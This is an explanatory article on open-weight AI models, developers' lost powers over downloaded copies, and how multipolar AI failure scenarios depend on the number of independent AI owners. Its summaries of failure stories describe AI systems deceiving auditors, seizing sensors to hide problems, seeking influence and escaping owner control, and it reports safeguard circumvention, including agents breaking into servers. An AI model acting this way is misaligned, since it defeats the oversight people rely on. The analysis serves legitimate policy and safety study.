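# Open-weight AI models and the number of independent AI owners in multipolar failure scenarios

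## Open weights, AI owners and multipolar failure

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published such models. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run, change and share the model without asking the company that made it. Other companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. The difference matters for forecasts in which humanity loses control of its affairs, or dies out, because many independent parties run capable AI systems and nobody can make them all stop. Those forecasts mostly assume that these independent parties will exist. Some people think open release creates them, while others think competing companies and governments would do so anyway.

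### Weights and access

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes them as the parameters that determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Training, which finds good values for the weights, takes far more computing power than running the finished model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting 60.8-gibibyte file runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop may have. The largest open models require much more hardware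 and skill to run.

People often call open-weight models open source, though most developers publish the weights and withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment involving over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use. The most important distinction for control is whether customers have the weights. With hosted access, they use the model through an app or a programming interface. Some may even fine-tune it (train it further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to change its behavior), but the weights stay on the provider's machines. Once the weights are released, customers have the file itself. A developer can release the weights at any time but can never take them back, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*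 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the defining features of open release.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, worked with OpenAI for nearly four years and offered OpenAI's models to its users. Then SpaceX bought Cursor, and in August OpenAI gave notice, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would wind the contract down. It proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date and withheld its future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it was ending the contract because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor may dispute that reason, but it has no technical means of keeping the models.

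Earlier in the year, Cursor had released its own coding model, Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining (the first, broad stage of training) came with Kimi's weights and that Cursor did the rest. Cursor had not disclosed any of this, and it became public only because Moonshot's employees examined the product. Cursor's use of Kimi was licensed. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that it was proud to have supplied the foundation and that Cursor accessed the model through the platform of a third company, Fireworks.

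If Moonshot had come to distrust SpaceX as OpenAI did, it could have invoked the licence or pressed Fireworks to drop Cursor as a customer. But it could not have taken the model away, because the weights were already public and Cursor could have loaded them on other machines. This example may soon be out of date, because DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware. A firm that does this doesn't need OpenAI's permission or Moonshot's weights.

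### What a developer can do before and after release

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting its own model can monitor and cap use, detect odd patterns, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses each of these powers over downloaded copies. The table groups the powers under five headings and shows what remains of each.

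| Power | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer sees requests and can investigate abuse | The developer sees nothing of the use |
| Limit | It caps requests and filters what goes in and comes out | The owner's hardware sets the cap, and the owner can switch the filters off |
| Patch | It changes the model for every user at once | It can publish a new version, which owners may ignore |
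| Suspend | It closes one account, or all of them | It can invoke the licence |
| Withdraw | It shuts the model down | It can take down the download page, while existing copies keep running |

Anthropic used several of these powers in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after one order to one company had cut off every user of the model for nearly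 three weeks.

With an open-weight model, a government has nobody to give such an order to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and hoped that users would switch to it. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

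Some safeguards remain after a model's weights are released. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get their copies, can delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for casual users, but not for determined ones. Copies also keep the developer's refusal training, at least until someone trains it out.

### Developers, hosts and owners

The Composer 2 affair involves three parties. The developer, here Moonshot, is the organisation that trained the model. The host, here Fireworks, is a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model for paying customers. The owner, here Cursor, decides what a running AI system is for and whether to stop it. Ownership in this sense has nothing to do with copyright. A firm that rents a model is also an owner because it chooses the work, but it depends on the developer's continuing consent.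 An owner is uncontrolled if the developer cannot monitor, restrict or end its use of a model.

The roles can overlap. Cursor did so much further training that one could fairly call it a developer as well. Tse and colleagues report that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats a company that modifies a model as its provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

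An open-weight model from a single developer may have thousands of owners. Download counts are a poor measure of how many, because one company's scripts may download the same file hundreds of times while other people get their copies second-hand. The number of modified versions is a slightly better measure. Toh and Jain note that public repositories hold millions of models, a substantial share of them modifications of comparatively few base releases, and Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. The owners of all these versions make decisions independently, but their systems are less independent because a flaw in a base model can appear in everything built on it.

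"Uncontrolled" describes an owner's relation to the developer, not how dangerous the owner is. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patient records off outside servers is an uncontrolled owner, but it is still subject to the law. An owner that uses a hosting service is also subject to the host, which can monitor, limit and cut off its customers much as a developer could.

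The term "uncontrolled owner" also leaves out some important parties. OpenAI can always switch off its own systems, so by this definition it is not an uncontrolled owner, even though neither Google nor the Chinese government can switch those systems off. If every developer withheld its weights, there might be no uncontrolled owners but still a dozen owners with no power to stop one another. Much of the disagreement about open release is about whether that dozen would be enough to cause a multipolar failure.

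### One power or several

Writers on the future of AI call a world multipolar if several independent parties hold comparable AI power, and unipolar if a single party dominates. The strict case of a unipolar world is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else was strong enough to stop.

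Bostrom writes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and the first example he lists is avoiding dangerous arms races. He suggests that such problems may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top. He also acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas a state that goes bad in a divided world has neighbours who may overtake it, intervene, or take in the people who leave.

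Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as in a liberal democracy. The number of AI owners therefore does not determine whether a world is multipolar. A world where a million firms and households each ran their own model would be unipolar if one authority could make any of them stop, while a world with two hostile states would be multipolar even if each had only one system.

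A multipolar failure story is a scenario in which humanity loses control or dies out through the interaction of many AI owners, with no single one to blame. The best-known examples come from Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, whose stories range from companies that automate to keep up with their rivals to countries that threaten each other with automatic retaliation. Critch compares the mechanism to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest walk on, and the straggler soon hurries to catch up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to detach one person from it. In the same way, Critch argues, shutting down one AI company or system may fail to halt a harmful process, because others take over its part. The argument applies only if each owner has reason to carry on while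 the others do, and if no agency can order them all to stop. The number of owners can be small, and one of Critch's stories involves only two countries.

The Fable 5 suspension is a small example of how one owner can be stopped while the capability remains available elsewhere. The order fully suspended the model it named. But when Anthropic tried the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report on other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, every model it tested could produce it. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had an interest in showing that its own model added nothing new and the demonstration concerned a single software flaw.

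### The reckless owner and the race

Arguments about open weights often conflate two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, a single owner does something terrible, deliberately or through carelessness. For example, a small group might strip the safeguards from a model and use it to help develop a weapon. In the second, companies or armies each hand a few more decisions to machines because their competitors have done so. No single step looks terrible, but people eventually lose the power to take the decisions back.

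The number of owners affects these two cases differently. Each additional person who holds a capable model might be the reckless one, so a rise from ten owners to ten thousand appears to increase the risk in the first case. In a race, the outcome depends on whether all the owners who matter can be brought to stop. If ten of them already cannot agree, it is far from obvious that adding thousands of smaller owners makes the position worse. Better screening or a quick shutdown might deal with one reckless owner, but stopping a race would require changing what the competitors stand to gain by continuing.

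Some events belong to both kinds. A war that starts when an automated warning system malfunctions is an accident, but Critch points out that it also happens because two countries armed themselves to retaliate without deliberating. He borrows the term "structural risk" for this second aspect, the danger that comes from the relationship between the parties.

Most of the safety literature on open weights is about reckless owners. The framework by Tse and colleagues, for example, covers misuse and accidents but deliberately leaves out loss of control and systemic risks because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add these risks if such evidence appears. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself and has an obvious stake in that judgement, though the judgement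 may still be right. But the lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because nobody has yet seen a race between AI owners run its course. It also doesn't support the opposite claim, that publishing weights makes such a race impossible to stop.

Two questions remain. Do the many owners in multipolar failure stories come mainly from open release, or would rival developers, states and customers of hosted models fill the same roles without it? And how would the odds of each kind of story change if the release regime (the laws, company policies and norms that determine which weights are released, when and on what conditions) changed?

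## Who owns the AI in the published failure stories, and how they got it

The best-known multipolar failure stories appeared between 2019 and 2025, and none is about open weights. They were written to show how a world full of capable AI might go wrong, and most include little about how so many people got it. Readers can still check how far each story depends on open release.

The test for whether a story needs open release is to suppose that nobody can download the weights of any capable model and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers still publish papers, companies still sell AI tools and hosted access, and governments still run their own projects. The story doesn't need open release if everyone in it could still get the AI they use and nobody gains the power to stop something that was unstoppable in the original. The second condition is needed because a firm that rents a model has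 a supplier who can cut it off, as Cursor found with OpenAI, so the story could end differently even if everyone in it still has AI.

A story that passes this test may still be more likely in a world with open weights, because open weights could cause some of the failures that can also happen without them.

### Tools from competing sellers

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. Its main story, the Production Web, has four versions. In version 1a, researchers "develop and publish an exciting new algorithm" that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management software, which firms in nearly every industry adopt because those already using it are pulling ahead. The most automated firms trade more and more with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities,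 until together they can operate without outside input. The public gets cheap goods and the firms' former employees get generous retirement packages, so it is hard to convince a court that the firms have done any harm. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong goals, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to close. The firms slowly use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

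The firms that use the software own it, and they get it from companies that compete to supply it. In version 1b, firms get the software the same way, but it replaces engineers before managers. In 1c, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand more detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the strict ones either follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way.

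Critch rewrote the story to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which is robust because it recovers from interference and agent-agnostic because the outcome hardly depends on who carries out which step. He thinks such a process is probably driven by a control loop, in which feedback pushes events back on course. In the Production Web, that feedback is competition. Firms that refuse to automate lose ground to firms that do, and countries with strict rules lose ground to those with looser ones. Critch thinks people could intervene by building AI systems with a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, although he admits that determining that level will take more work.

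Another such rewrite would remove downloadable weights, and versions 1a to 1c would still mostly work. The toolmakers can rent out their software, and a firm has the same reason to automate whether it rents or holds a copy. In 1a, though, a firm inside the network develops an engineering version of the software and uses it to upgrade the original. A firm that only rented the software would need the toolmaker's permission to do this, or would have to train its own model.

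Renting also lets the toolmakers shut the AI off. In 1c Critch gives a reason why a government might not force them to do so. Officials who want to shut the network down would have to fight a civil war against the firms "and the people depending on them to survive". They would face the same obstacle if the firms rented everything, but only if people came to depend on the network before becoming alarmed by it. A government that became alarmed early could give a few toolmakers the kind of order that Anthropic received in June 2026. If every firm had its own copy, the government would have to order thousands of firms instead.

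### Software that anyone may take

In version 1d, a fictional company called CoinMart has invented a digital currency and wants people to trade in it. On day 1 it releases "open-source software for automated bargaining", which outside developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run as software and make their own deals and payments. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Many buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and many use "open-source machine learning techniques" to start AI research programmes. By day 90 many can predict how human institutions, including the stock market, will behave, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each of which takes about six hours to assemble.

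If CoinMart could not give its software away, it could still run the software on its own servers and rent it to developers. It would want to, because it needs a large number of transactions. The DAOs could therefore appear on much the same schedule, but for the first few months CoinMart could switch them all off. It probably wouldn't, since nothing alarming has happened by then and the DAOs are creating the demand it wanted. Once the DAOs have their own hardware and research, CoinMart's ability to cut off their access would matter much less.

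In 1d, open release adds owners and also removes the one party that could have stopped them all. It may even leave some of the DAOs with no human owner. Of these stories, 1d best supports the idea that open release is the problem. Still, it has only dozens of DAOs, and just three of them carry out the ending.

### States that build their own

Critch's Flash War has two AI owners. Country A develops AI to monitor foreign arsenals, and "Country B does the same". In one variant, each country's system retaliates automatically against any attack it detects. In the other, human officers monitor the output and have public instructions to retaliate. In both variants, Country A's system malfunctions and everyone dies. Removing open-weight models would not change the outcome, because each country built its own system. It would matter only if Country B had been unable to build one and had started from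 someone else's model, and nothing in the story suggests that.

A week after Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which also involves rivalry between two states. AI systems run factories, invest money, design drones and advise the US military on what to buy. People soon stop understanding the details and judge the systems by results, some of which are fraudulent. The narrator's financial adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme, and his factory conspires with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Each time, people respond with better audits and more sensors, and train the systems to avoid anything that would later look bad. This works for years. Eventually, machines that have learned to prevent reports of trouble take over the sensors, and the reports stay perfect even though humans are dead or powerless.

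The owners in Christiano's story are companies, investors, private individuals and the armed forces of at least two countries. Christiano does not say how they got their AI. His narrator speaks of training "my financial advisors", which might mean fine-tuning a rented model or might be a figure of speech.

One episode does resemble the usual worry about open weights. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort, the harm is very hard to trace "to any legal person", and every city needs automated defences. People respond with new rules, more cameras and complete inventories of everyone who could build a drone capable of killing, and after that someone is always held responsible for the damage. Humanity still loses, even though it has brought the reckless owners under control.

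Humanity loses in Christiano's story because nobody will stop alone. At one stage people still understand the system well enough to shut it down, but Christiano writes that a country that did so would be resigning itself to "military irrelevance" unless China did the same. Two governments are enough to produce that deadlock. If no one could download weights, the drone episode might be shorter or milder, but the rest of the story would be the same.

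### AI from no particular supplier

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) had described two slower ways of losing control two years earlier. In the first, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they care about, such as fewer crimes. Companies, police forces and legislatures drift towards the measurable goals, and people gradually lose the power to correct them. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because seeming helpful is a good way to gain it. Institutions come to rely on these systems, and then a war or natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures from which people can't recover.

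Christiano assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI" without giving further detail. He adds that if progress were very fast, the same basic problems would occur "within an AI lab rather than across the world", so this story can happen with a single owner.

The number of owners could still affect the odds of failure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that once influence-seeking systems exist, a messy and distributed world gives them more opportunities to spread. In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he makes the related point that the world can become hard for humans to understand when many AI systems are operating, partly because the systems think very quickly and have seen far more data about their own domains than any person has.

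*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a catastrophe that nobody plans. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without them. In the United States, wages make up around 60% of national output and consumer spending around 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human police who might refuse an order. If AI does the work, these institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

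Competition drives the change. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and states face the same choice in defence and administration. The remedies also interfere with each other. For example, government support for people who have lost their wages makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. A country that holds back to protect its citizens may become weaker than countries that don't, so the paper calls for international coordination.

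The owners are firms, states and individuals, but Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they get their models. They note only that AI can be "replicated at the cost of computing resources", which could describe a provider starting more copies of a hosted model for its customers as well as it describes a download. If three companies rented AI to the whole economy, workers would still lose their wages, and the government would depend on taxes from those companies instead of from citizens. This might even strengthen the argument about government revenue, because a few very profitable suppliers could be easier to tax than thousands of firms running free models.

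The paper's suggestion that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves" does depend on who holds the weights. A system on a provider's servers can own itself only as long as the provider allows it. To be safe from the provider, it would need a copy of its weights on machines the provider doesn't control, and open release is the simplest way for such a copy to exist. The rest of the argument works without self-owning systems.

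### Many versions of one model

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) comes closest to making the number of versions the cause of the disaster. It begins with two fictional futures. In the good one, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it to companies and governments so cheaply that few others develop their own, so OpenMind's careful researchers shape nearly all the AI in the world. In the bad one, there is "a much wider range of actors utilizing their own versions of AI agents". Users adapt the agents to their own purposes, and the less responsible companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the new instruction tend to do better because they have more options, and other companies copy them.

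Hendrycks argues that this amounts to natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. This can happen without open weights. Hendrycks mentions militaries with their own large AI projects, individuals who "fine-tune a generic AI model", and corporations that copy better designs. A provider can offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights. Traits can also pass between models that share no weights. Kulveit and colleagues describe how news coverage of "Sydney", the volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, became part of later training data. Other companies' models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

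The mathematics of selection helps to show what open release might add. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies keep the trait unchanged, it reduces to

change in the average = covariance of the trait with the number of copies ÷ average number of copies

The covariance measures how far individuals with more of the trait also leave more copies, and it doesn't depend on the size of the population. Suppose that half of all AI agents will break the law when it benefits them, and that these agents leave 10% more copies than the others. Their share rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one round, whether there are a hundred agents or a hundred million. Adding owners makes a difference if their agents behave differently and spread at different rates, but not if they all run the same agent unchanged.

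Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. Open release probably increases variation, because owners can remove safeguards that a provider would insist on. A provider that finds customers instructing agents to avoid getting caught can close their accounts, although a provider worried about losing business to rivals may prefer not to look. So the story would still happen without downloadable weights, but probably more slowly. It wouldn't become the OpenMind story, which requires one dominant developer, because a ban on open weights could still leave a dozen developers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, also describes "an ecosystem of competing AIs", which competing developers can build without releasing their weights.

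### Ideas, code and weights

The table gives the result for each story.

| Story | Owners | Route to AI | Without downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web 1a–1c | Firms in nearly every industry | Tools that competing companies build on a published algorithm | Still runs, but toolmakers can cut off firms that rent |
| Production Web 1d | Dozens of DAOs | Open-source bargaining software, then their own research | Runs only if CoinMart rents out the software and leaves it on for the first few months |
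| Flash War | Two states | Each builds its own system | Unchanged |
| *What failure looks like* | Companies, police, governments and armies, or a single laboratory | Not given | Unchanged |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Companies, investors, individuals, the US and China | Not given | Unchanged, except perhaps for the drones |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | Firms, states, individuals and perhaps some AI systems | Not given | Unchanged, except for AI systems that own themselves |
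| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks) | Corporations, militaries and individuals | Own projects, fine-tuning and copying of rivals' designs | Still runs, probably more slowly |

Where these stories involve openness, it is openness of ideas or code. The researchers in Production Web 1a publish an idea, an algorithm that anyone may read but only those who can pay for training can turn into a capable model. This fits the story, in which the algorithm goes first to "various competing tech companies" and reaches everyone else as a product. CoinMart releases code, which saves other people from writing the program themselves, but if the program relies on a trained model, they still have to get the model from somewhere. Published weights also remove the cost of training, leaving only the much smaller cost of running the model.

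Each step lets in more owners, and a rule about one need not affect the others. A ban on publishing weights would not affect the algorithm in 1a. Software that bargains by email in ordinary language would today almost certainly use a language model, so the ban's effect on 1d depends on whether CoinMart's package included the model's weights, which Critch doesn't specify. If it did, 1d is effectively an open-weight story. If the package sent its requests to a hosted model, the DAOs would depend on that model's developer from the start, and the open-source code would give them very little independence.

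### What the authors left out

Three of the seven stories in the table don't cover how the owners got their AI, because they are about what happens once AI is everywhere. The omission doesn't mean their writers think open weights are unimportant. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a more formal classification of AI dangers, has the same gap, listing gradual loss of control as a "multi-agent" risk and the responsible entity as "variable".

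This is a good objection to arguing from the stories' silence, but the test is whether the characters could get their AI without open-weight models. Most of them clearly could. A bank can rent a model, a large toolmaker can train one, and the US military can have one built.

The objection is stronger at the point, common to most of these stories, where people discover that they can't stop. The usual explanation is that the machines have become too useful, too widespread or too well defended. The stories rarely specify who supplies the machines, so they don't have to explain why the supplier keeps going. If every model ran on the servers of a dozen developers, the explanation would have to cover those developers and the governments that regulate them. Flash War and Christiano's 2021 story already provide such an explanation, since both include two states that don't trust each other. Production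 Web 1a doesn't, and Critch has to add the civil war in 1c to provide one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Kasirzadeh, helps explain the gap. It points out that this literature shares the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Uninterrupted progress requires developers to keep training better models and customers to keep receiving them. An author who assumes uninterrupted progress therefore also assumes that no developer or government cuts off the supply, whether or not anyone can download the weights.

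These stories are also invented, and none is presented as a forecast. Hendrycks calls his "speculative". Christiano puts his 2021 story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of three counts: how hard it is to make AI do what people want, how competently society responds, and how badly things turn out. He suspects that society would be less competent and less united than the one he describes. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* sketches an alternative in which things go wrong much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and stealing from people until the mechanisms for correcting them break down. He thought that version was worth working out but did not write it. Uncontrolled owners would probably matter more there than in any of the stories in the table, because nobody would have built the inventories and cameras that dealt with the drones.

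## The view that open release creates owners nobody can restrain

Some researchers think openness creates the many independent AI owners that multipolar failure scenarios assume. Their most detailed argument, in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), predates downloadable chatbots. Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did much of this, and OpenAI, then new, had named itself for openness.

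Bostrom was concerned with two long-term problems: how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend (the control problem), and how to get whoever holds such systems to use them for the common good (the political problem). He thought openness would affect both, mostly by narrowing the gaps between competitors in the race to build advanced AI.

### Why a closer race is more dangerous

AI developers differ in their ideas, code, computing power and data. If they share ideas and code, only computing power and data separate them. Computing power is fairly widespread and anyone with money can buy it, whereas a secret breakthrough may belong to a single laboratory. Bostrom therefore expected openness to increase the number of organisations with AI close to the best, and to shrink the leader's margin over the rest.

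A developer with a small lead may lose it to a less careful rival by pausing for safety work. Some of this work may depend on the details of a particular system, so nobody can do it until the rest of the system is ready. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. A developer with a nine-month lead can do it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind. Bostrom adds that a large enough group of rivals will probably include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards, and that a larger group finds it harder to agree on restraint.

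A small lead also rules out safety measures that make a system perform worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slower system for a while as it looked for a safety method that slowed it less, or arranged a worldwide agreement to keep the unsafe version from ever running. A developer with rivals close behind would lose its lead before it could do either.

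Finally, Bostrom thinks openness makes a singleton, or single top authority, less likely. He worries about lacking one if some technology made attack much cheaper than defence. His example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to guard against. If many independent parties could make it, one of them would eventually release it, in a war or a blackmail attempt or by accident. An authority that could bind everyone might prevent this, and Bostrom suggests that it would be easier to create if only a few parties held advanced AI at the start. He also notes that openness about science and code would make it harder for a government to take over AI development, because the work would be spread across many countries.

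The argument depends on certain conditions, and Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative. If developers can do most of the safety work years in advance, a close race is much less dangerous. Openness could even make the race less intense if developers trusted that they would share in the benefits even if they lost. If advanced AI is still far away, ideas published today would probably have spread by then anyway, so a developer could publish now and stop later. Bostrom points out that a developer who keeps the option to stop can't credibly promise to share the final result.

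### From code to weights

Bostrom was writing about the knowledge needed to build AI, while the present dispute is mostly about finished models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) explains that early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy be "their own frontier lab". According to the essay, people who have an open-weight model today can use it "but not improve upon it".

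In one respect, releasing weights shares more than Bostrom had in mind. He expected computing power and data to keep separating developers after they had shared their code, but weights contain the results of using both. A firm that could never afford to train gpt-oss-120b can still run it, but it gets only that model. *Beyond the Binary* points out that users can't reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes developers that publish weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, from those that also publish training data and code, such as the research institute Ai2, whose releases are much closer to what Bostrom meant by openness.

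His argument about pausing therefore applies only weakly to people who download weights. If the leader pauses for six months, a downloaded model does not improve in that time. The rivals that could overtake the leader are those that can train models, whether or not they publish their weights. Downloaded weights do give such rivals some help. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 instead of pretraining its own model, so "not improve upon it" is too strong. But by Cursor's account, its own further training took about three quarters of the computing power used for the final model.

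The argument about burdensome safeguards carries over better, because safeguards can interfere with using a model as well as building one. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Hugging Face had this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July. It used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. A firm without such a good reason can avoid safeguards the same way. Every customer who leaves puts pressure on hosted providers to screen less strictly, and nobody in this kind of competition needs to train a new model.

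The worry about cheap weapons applies almost unchanged to open-weight models, because a person who wants help with a dangerous organism needs only one sufficiently capable model and doesn't need to be able to build its successor.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The current form of this view starts from the claim that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A developer that withholds a harmless model loses a year's benefits if it publishes the model a year later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake. So when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, there is a case for waiting, because the developer can still decide later whether to publish.

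People on both sides of the debate accept that developers can't recall open weights or add safeguards to them later. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* (2026), a Hindustan Times editorial in favour of open weights, concedes both points. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites them as reasons to think open weights are riskier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* (2026). He is especially worried about biology, where he thinks a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences would take years. But he says Anthropic has never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His critics say Anthropic is protecting its business from cheaper competitors.

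Irreversibility matters most if developers can't reliably tell beforehand which models are dangerous. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss in 2025. The company delayed the release for more testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. They object that this standard is "a moving target". If every developer compares its model with what is already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and small increases in danger could add up to a large one. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

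Astral Codex Ten agrees that open weights are probably unsustainable but would wait for the first serious harm before restricting them. The essay argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and frighten governments into a ban. It acknowledges that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the small attack might never come. A ban would also leave everyone with the models they had already downloaded, so the plan works only if none of those models can be used for an attack much worse than the first.

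### Safeguards and agreements that don't reach the copies

A developer tests one version of a model, but its owners may run many others. Toh and Jain argue that people can learn little from a safety evaluation about versions that others have fine-tuned, merged with other models or built into agents. People can build further versions from these, so the models in use drift further from the one the developer tested. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and says that standard tests often miss the damage. This matters because most owners in multipolar failure scenarios are ordinary firms. A bank, for example, could train a model on its own records and make it less cautious without noticing.

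Licences don't solve the problem either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* reports allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes. A developer that hosts its model at least has a chance of detecting misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported the accounts of people who had used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic could not have banned these users if they had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

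The same problem affects any agreement to stop. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told AFP in September 2026 that the world needs something like nuclear arms control for AI, and that all firms must comply. In his remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he doesn't mention open weights, but a treaty of this kind would work by binding companies. If OpenAI, Google and Moonshot all agreed to switch off their servers, the copies of Moonshot's models on other people's computers would keep running, and the signatories would have no list of who held them.

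At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li noted that papers on nuclear physics are public while uranium is regulated, and argued for similar degrees of openness in AI, according to Cadena 3's *Expertos en IA debaten la regulación*. Weights fit neither category well, because they are a finished product, like enriched uranium, but can be copied like a physics paper. Computing power is a closer match for uranium, and Bostrom thought governments could control it to some extent.

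*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) applies the argument to loss of control. It argues that even if Anthropic learns to control Claude perfectly, other people will still run open models, and many of them will use few controls or none. The essay concludes that there is no plan for this danger, although it doesn't support regulating open models today and considers them an important public good.

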